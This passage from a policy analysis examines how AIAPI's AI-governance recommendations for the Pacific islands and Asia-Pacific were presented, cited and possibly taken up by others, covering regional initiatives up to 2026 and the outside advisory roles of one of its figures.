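AIAPI pointed the islands to guidelines from the United States, China and the European Union, and to the strategies of Australia and New Zealand. It also recommended working with ASEAN under a memorandum of understanding that ASEAN and the Forum signed in 2023. Singh's summary does not mention the OECD AI Principles or the UNESCO Recommendation.

AIAPI argued that the islands had a "late-mover advantage", since they could pick the best practices from countries that had regulated first. They can avoid some early mistakes, but the three large powers regulate in very different ways, and each relies on institutions that the islands lack. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, needs regulators who can inspect a company's documents and a market large enough that suppliers will comply to stay in it, and Tuvalu has neither. The advantage therefore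 depends on having people who can tell which parts of a foreign law would work at home, and this is the best argument for the Facility.

The UNESCO Recommendation would have been a more natural starting point, since fourteen of the sixteen belong to UNESCO. Forbes and colleagues moved to this view in 2026, when they called the Recommendation "a useful template for adaptation" in Fiji. The islands had no shared text of their own until September 2026, when the Forum's leaders endorsed their first regional AI principles.

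### Forbes and Brimble at the Asian Development Bank

Forbes and Brimble spoke at ADB's annual conference on digital technology in Manila on 24 September 2024. ADB designed the event for its staff, consultants, contractors and development partners, so the advice went mainly to people who finance and run projects, and only indirectly to governments.

Forbes's slides were titled *The Responsible Use and Development of AI in Asean* (2024). ASEAN had published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics that February. Forbes was on a panel about infrastructure and skills with speakers from Google Cloud, LinkedIn, a Taiwanese computing centre and the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

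Brimble, an economist who used to work for the ADB, spoke in the next session, on ethics and governance. *Building Responsible AI Ecosystems in the Asia Pacific Region* (Brimble, 2024) contains eight calls to action for the whole Asia-Pacific. Five of them correspond to the four recommendations AIAPI made to governments in 2023.

| AIAPI's advice in 2023 | Brimble's calls in 2024 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
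| Work with universities, industry and civil society | Public-private collaboration | Very little |
| Keep public trust, monitor compliance and assign responsibility | Audits in critical sectors; ethics boards and independent oversight bodies | Names sectors and methods, but omits public consultation |
| Join international forums | Cross-border cooperation | Adds common practices and harmonised data protection laws |
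| Keep revising the rules, with sandboxes and self-regulation | Comprehensive regulations; sandboxes | Omits self-regulation |

The other three calls are for access to AI in poor and rural areas, education and retraining, and AI that serves environmental and development goals. The slides also describe AIAPI's mission as "the responsible development and adoption" of AI. Responsible AI means managing the technology's risks and having someone answer for its effects, so the duty falls on people and organisations, while "trustworthy" describes the system.

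The advice became most concrete on compliance. In 2023 AIAPI had asked for a monitoring system without saying who should monitor what. Brimble named health care, finance and education as sectors where governments should enforce audits, and called for oversight bodies independent of the companies. In the earlier example of the bank's loan software, the government should therefore require an audit and have an independent body oversee the bank, but the rejected applicants would still have no way to challenge the decision. Brimble did not say how often auditors should return, what standard they should use or who should pay them.

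In the heading for the last four calls, Brimble asked for "AI Technical Assistance Facilities" to help countries build institutions and regulations. This extended the Pacific proposal to the rest of the region, where countries such as Cambodia might also lack the staff to follow AIAPI's advice. The ADB was a sensible audience because it already pays for technical assistance in its poorer member countries. Before it could fund a facility, the ADB would still have needed a cost estimate, a host and a first group of countries.

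## Who has used the recommendations, and Forbes's advice to companies

Other writers have cited AIAPI's work, but there is no public sign that a government or funder has adopted a recommendation because of it. An endorsement requires more than a citation, because a person or organisation independent of AIAPI must say that a recommendation is right. To show adoption, a government or funder would have to credit AIAPI in a decision, budget or programme document, since many organisations give similar advice and a government could have taken the idea from any of them.

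### Citations

The Devpolicy Blog article of July 2025 makes the fullest case for the Technical Assistance Facility since the 2024 report. Brimble, one of its two authors, chairs AIAPI's board, so AIAPI is promoting its own proposal. Fijivillage and the Pacific Island Times reprinted the article, which brought it more readers in the region but did not add a new supporter of the proposal.

The other author, David Hua, has no stated post at AIAPI. Hua worked as a research assistant on a project for Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, in which the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) consulted around 200 people. According to UTS, the researchers settled on five priorities for the Pacific and Southeast Asia: regulation; human rights; climate; infrastructure and skills; and regional cooperation. The project was to produce a roadmap for the department's future training and support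 in the two regions, according to UTS's *Promoting safe, responsible and effective AI in the Pacific and Southeast Asia*. Three of the priorities overlap with AIAPI's recommendations, but UTS does not mention AIAPI, and Pacific officials would probably mention laws, skills and cooperation to anyone who asked what they needed.

The clearest independent support comes from Hilman Palaon, a research fellow at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Palaon's article in East Asia Forum takes a list of obstacles from AIAPI's report, including weak infrastructure and missing strategies and rules, and suggests that a technical assistance facility could supply the expertise for national AI strategies. This is close to an endorsement, although Palaon doesn't credit AIAPI with the idea or say who should pay for it. The Lowy Institute's website carries the same article, so the two copies count as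 one source.

The Strategist quotes AIAPI on the islands' "late-mover advantage" but uses the phrase for a different purpose. Its article calls for Australia and the European Union to work together in a contest between great powers over AI norms.

In Southeast Asia, AIAPI seems to have been closer to the people writing the guidance. *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* (Gonzalez, Kaul, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites a draft that AIAPI shared as workshop reading in December 2023. The research brief, a joint project of the United States' aid agency, two consulting firms and the ASEAN Secretariat, takes two facts from the draft: an ASEAN science committee was looking for the most urgent gaps in the rules on generative AI, and it planned to finish a discussion paper in early 2024. Neither fact is a recommendation, but the draft and the planned paper have almost the same title, which suggests that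 AIAPI was helping to prepare the paper.

ASEAN updated its AI guide in January 2025 to cover generative AI. Later that year, in a reply to Amanda Watson's comment on the Devpolicy article, AIAPI mentioned the update as an example of how often AI policy needs revising, but did not claim any part in it. The discussion paper may have contributed, but only ASEAN's own documents could show that.

There is little sign that anyone outside AIAPI has used the reports of 2021 to 2023.

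### The Facility and the Pacific principles

No Pacific Islands AI Technical Assistance Facility appears to exist as of December 2026. Forbes and Brimble do not mention one in their 2026 chapter on Fiji, even where Forbes and colleagues call on small island states to pool resources and expertise.

The islands have moved faster on AI principles. In July 2025, Hua and Brimble wrote that neither the Pacific Islands Forum nor the region's technology ministers had issued a statement on AI. A year later the ministers endorsed the Pacific Digital and Artificial Intelligence Technology Principles, according to PINA's *Pacific AI principles endorsed* (2026). The Forum's foreign ministers backed them in August, and its leaders endorsed them in Palau in September.

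PINA's *Pacific Leaders set AI rules, push stronger digital connectivity* (2026) reports that the leaders want AI to be "human-centred, inclusive and aligned with Pacific values", with transparency, accountability and meaningful human oversight. They also want to protect Pacific languages and traditional knowledge. Governments will test and adapt the principles before leaders consider a regional governance framework in 2027, according to PINA's *Pacific Ministers back AI rules and safer digital spaces as connectivity expands* (2026).

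Hua and Brimble had said the Forum and the technology ministers were well placed to lead, and they did. This is weak evidence of influence, because these were the obvious bodies to act and The Strategist had suggested the Forum as a place to discuss a regional approach a month before Hua and Brimble's article. PINA's coverage does not link the principles to AIAPI.

The leaders also called for more Pacific skills and capacity, which the Facility was meant to build, but Tuvalu will need more than principles to get an AI specialist. The foreign ministers want the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, to open an office in the region, which is the closest thing to a new permanent office. They expected a final decision at the agency's conference in November 2026. The office might host shared AI experts, though it would mainly work on telecommunications.

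### Similar help from Australia and the OECD

Australia is paying for some of the help that AIAPI wanted. Standards Australia's *Responsible Adoption of AI in the Pacific* describes a project that runs from 1 June 2026 to 31 March 2027 in Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga and Vanuatu. The project team will assess how prepared each government is, write a guidance paper for each country and test the papers with officials in workshops. It will also produce templates for managing risks, buying AI systems and checking them. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the firm Ethical AI Consulting are helping with the work.

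The budget is about 420,000 Australian dollars, according to the Australian High Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkits for the Pacific* (2026), or 70,000 dollars per country if shared equally. That should pay for a guidance paper and some workshops, but not a lasting team of specialists. The project also leaves out ten of the sixteen islands in AIAPI's report, including Niue and Tuvalu, which would gain most from sharing experts. Hua and Brimble had complained that earlier support for AI in the region was "mostly one-off in nature", and this ten-month project is open to the same complaint unless Australia extends it.

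In Southeast Asia, the OECD has been developing an AI Policy Toolkit to help governments apply the OECD AI Principles. Over 80 experts and policymakers met in Tokyo in May 2025 to discuss AI policy in the region. That August, 20 senior policymakers and experts helped shape the toolkit at a workshop in Bangkok, according to the OECD's article *A dynamic dialogue with Southeast Asia*. They described a shortage of good data in local languages, reliance on foreign computing power, and technology that changes faster than governments can design funding programmes. At a second workshop, in March 2026, officials gave feedback on the toolkit's main features. The OECD scheduled the first release for 2 June 2026.

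The toolkit combines a self-assessment that helps governments find their gaps with a collection of policies that other countries have tried. This could fix a weakness in AIAPI's 2023 report, which gave Cambodia and Japan the same four recommendations. Cambodian officials could identify their own gaps and then look up what a comparable country had done, if the collection includes policies a poor country can afford.

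Standards Australia, the Australian government and the OECD do not credit AIAPI in their descriptions of this work. The OECD also had its own principles and policy database to build on. Both programmes show that AIAPI identified real needs, but other organisations could easily have noticed them on their own.

### Forbes's articles and interviews

Forbes's contributor page on the Tech Policy Press website says AIAPI has collaborated with development organisations, officials and industry leaders. The page doesn't name them, so it doesn't show whether any of them followed AIAPI's advice.

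The most specific advice under Forbes's name is in the chapter on Fiji. Forbes and two co-authors ask Fiji to finish and implement its AI ethics framework, invest in cloud and computing infrastructure, train local people and persuade them to stay, and raise money for research. They don't rank these steps, although Fiji has no national budget line for AI research and could hardly do everything at once. Keeping trained people should probably come first, since a computing centre is of little use without staff to run it.

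Forbes gave companies advice in two interviews. In June 2024, Forbes said that AI should be used "in sectors that really matter", and gave the example of climate change, where little time remains to meet sustainability goals and AI might speed up progress (SiliconANGLE, *Qlik Council looks to accelerate responsible adoption of enterprise AI*, 2024). A year later, Forbes said that the people who would thrive were those "learning alongside technology", and stressed the value of working across disciplines (SiliconANGLE, *Qlik AI Council sets the bar for ethical, human-centered AI*, 2025).

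Forbes's advice is sensible but very general. An insurer deciding whether to let AI screen its claims would learn from it to involve lawyers and claims staff as well as engineers, but not what to test or when to switch the system off. Brimble's call for audits in critical sectors, made a few months after the first interview, is more useful because an insurer could act on it.

A company that follows Forbes's advice on climate should also check that its AI system prevents more emissions than it causes. AI systems use a lot of electricity, and The Strategist warns that this could worsen climate change in a region already suffering from it. Forum leaders raised the same concern in 2026.

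### The Qlik and Dubai roles

Forbes gave both interviews at the annual conference of Qlik, an American company that sells software for combining and analysing data. In January 2024 Forbes became one of the first four members of Qlik's AI Council. The others were the author Nina Schick, the AI auditor Rumman Chowdhury and the Oxford professor Michael Bronstein. Qlik (2024) announced that the members would guide its research, inform its product plans, teach its staff about AI and help ensure that customers use its AI responsibly. Forbes was still on the council in 2026, according to GulfTech News.

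The council's public message is mostly about data. On its page about the council, Qlik says it wants organisations to build AI on "clean, trusted and governed data that will prevent biased applications". Good data helps, but it does not prevent bias. A bank's lending records might be complete and accurate but still reflect years of unfairly refusing loans to people from one district. A model trained on those records would learn to refuse people from that district too. The message also suits Qlik commercially, because its software includes data management.

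Schick described the council as both a watchdog and a guide, according to SiliconANGLE's 2025 article. Qlik's description fits only a guide. A watchdog needs the power to publish its findings or stop a product, and Qlik mentions neither. Qlik also gives no example of a product it changed on the council's advice. The interviews took place in a promotional setting, since SiliconANGLE's video channel was a paid media partner of the conference. SiliconANGLE discloses this and says Qlik had no control over the content.

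Qlik did not say in its announcement whether it pays the members. Even an unpaid seat brings publicity and contacts, which give a member a reason not to offend the company. This could become a serious conflict of interest if AIAPI helped run the Technical Assistance Facility and the Facility advised governments on buying data software, since Qlik might bid. In the 2025 interview Forbes praised Qlik for bringing "so much diversity into the same room". Forbes does not discuss how the role might affect AIAPI's independence in either article.

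There is some evidence that the role has not softened AIAPI's advice. In slides for the Asian Development Bank eight months after Forbes joined the council, Brimble left out the earlier support for self-regulation and called for audits and independent oversight, which most software companies would find more demanding. Forbes's speaker biography for eCommerce Expo Asia discloses that Forbes advises Qlik on its AI products, but the byline on the Fiji chapter and the Tech Policy Press biography do not. A short statement of outside roles and payments in each AIAPI report would let readers judge for themselves. There seems to be no published criticism of the reports or of Forbes's advisory roles apart from Watson's comment on national AI strategies.

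Forbes's other advisory role is on a Dubai International Financial Centre committee on personal data in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The centre is a business district with its own data protection law. Its rules on this subject, known as Regulation 10, have been in force since 1 September 2023, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023).

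Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) explains that Regulation 10 borrows concepts from OECD guidelines and from British and European data protection law. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* reports that in 2026 the centre proposed changes to Regulation 10 and a new regulation on accreditation and certification, and invited comments until 18 July. AIAPI left open in 2023 who should check that companies follow the rules, and certification is one way to decide that. Forbes's biographies give the committee's subject but not its advice, so they don't show whether Forbes was involved in the proposal.
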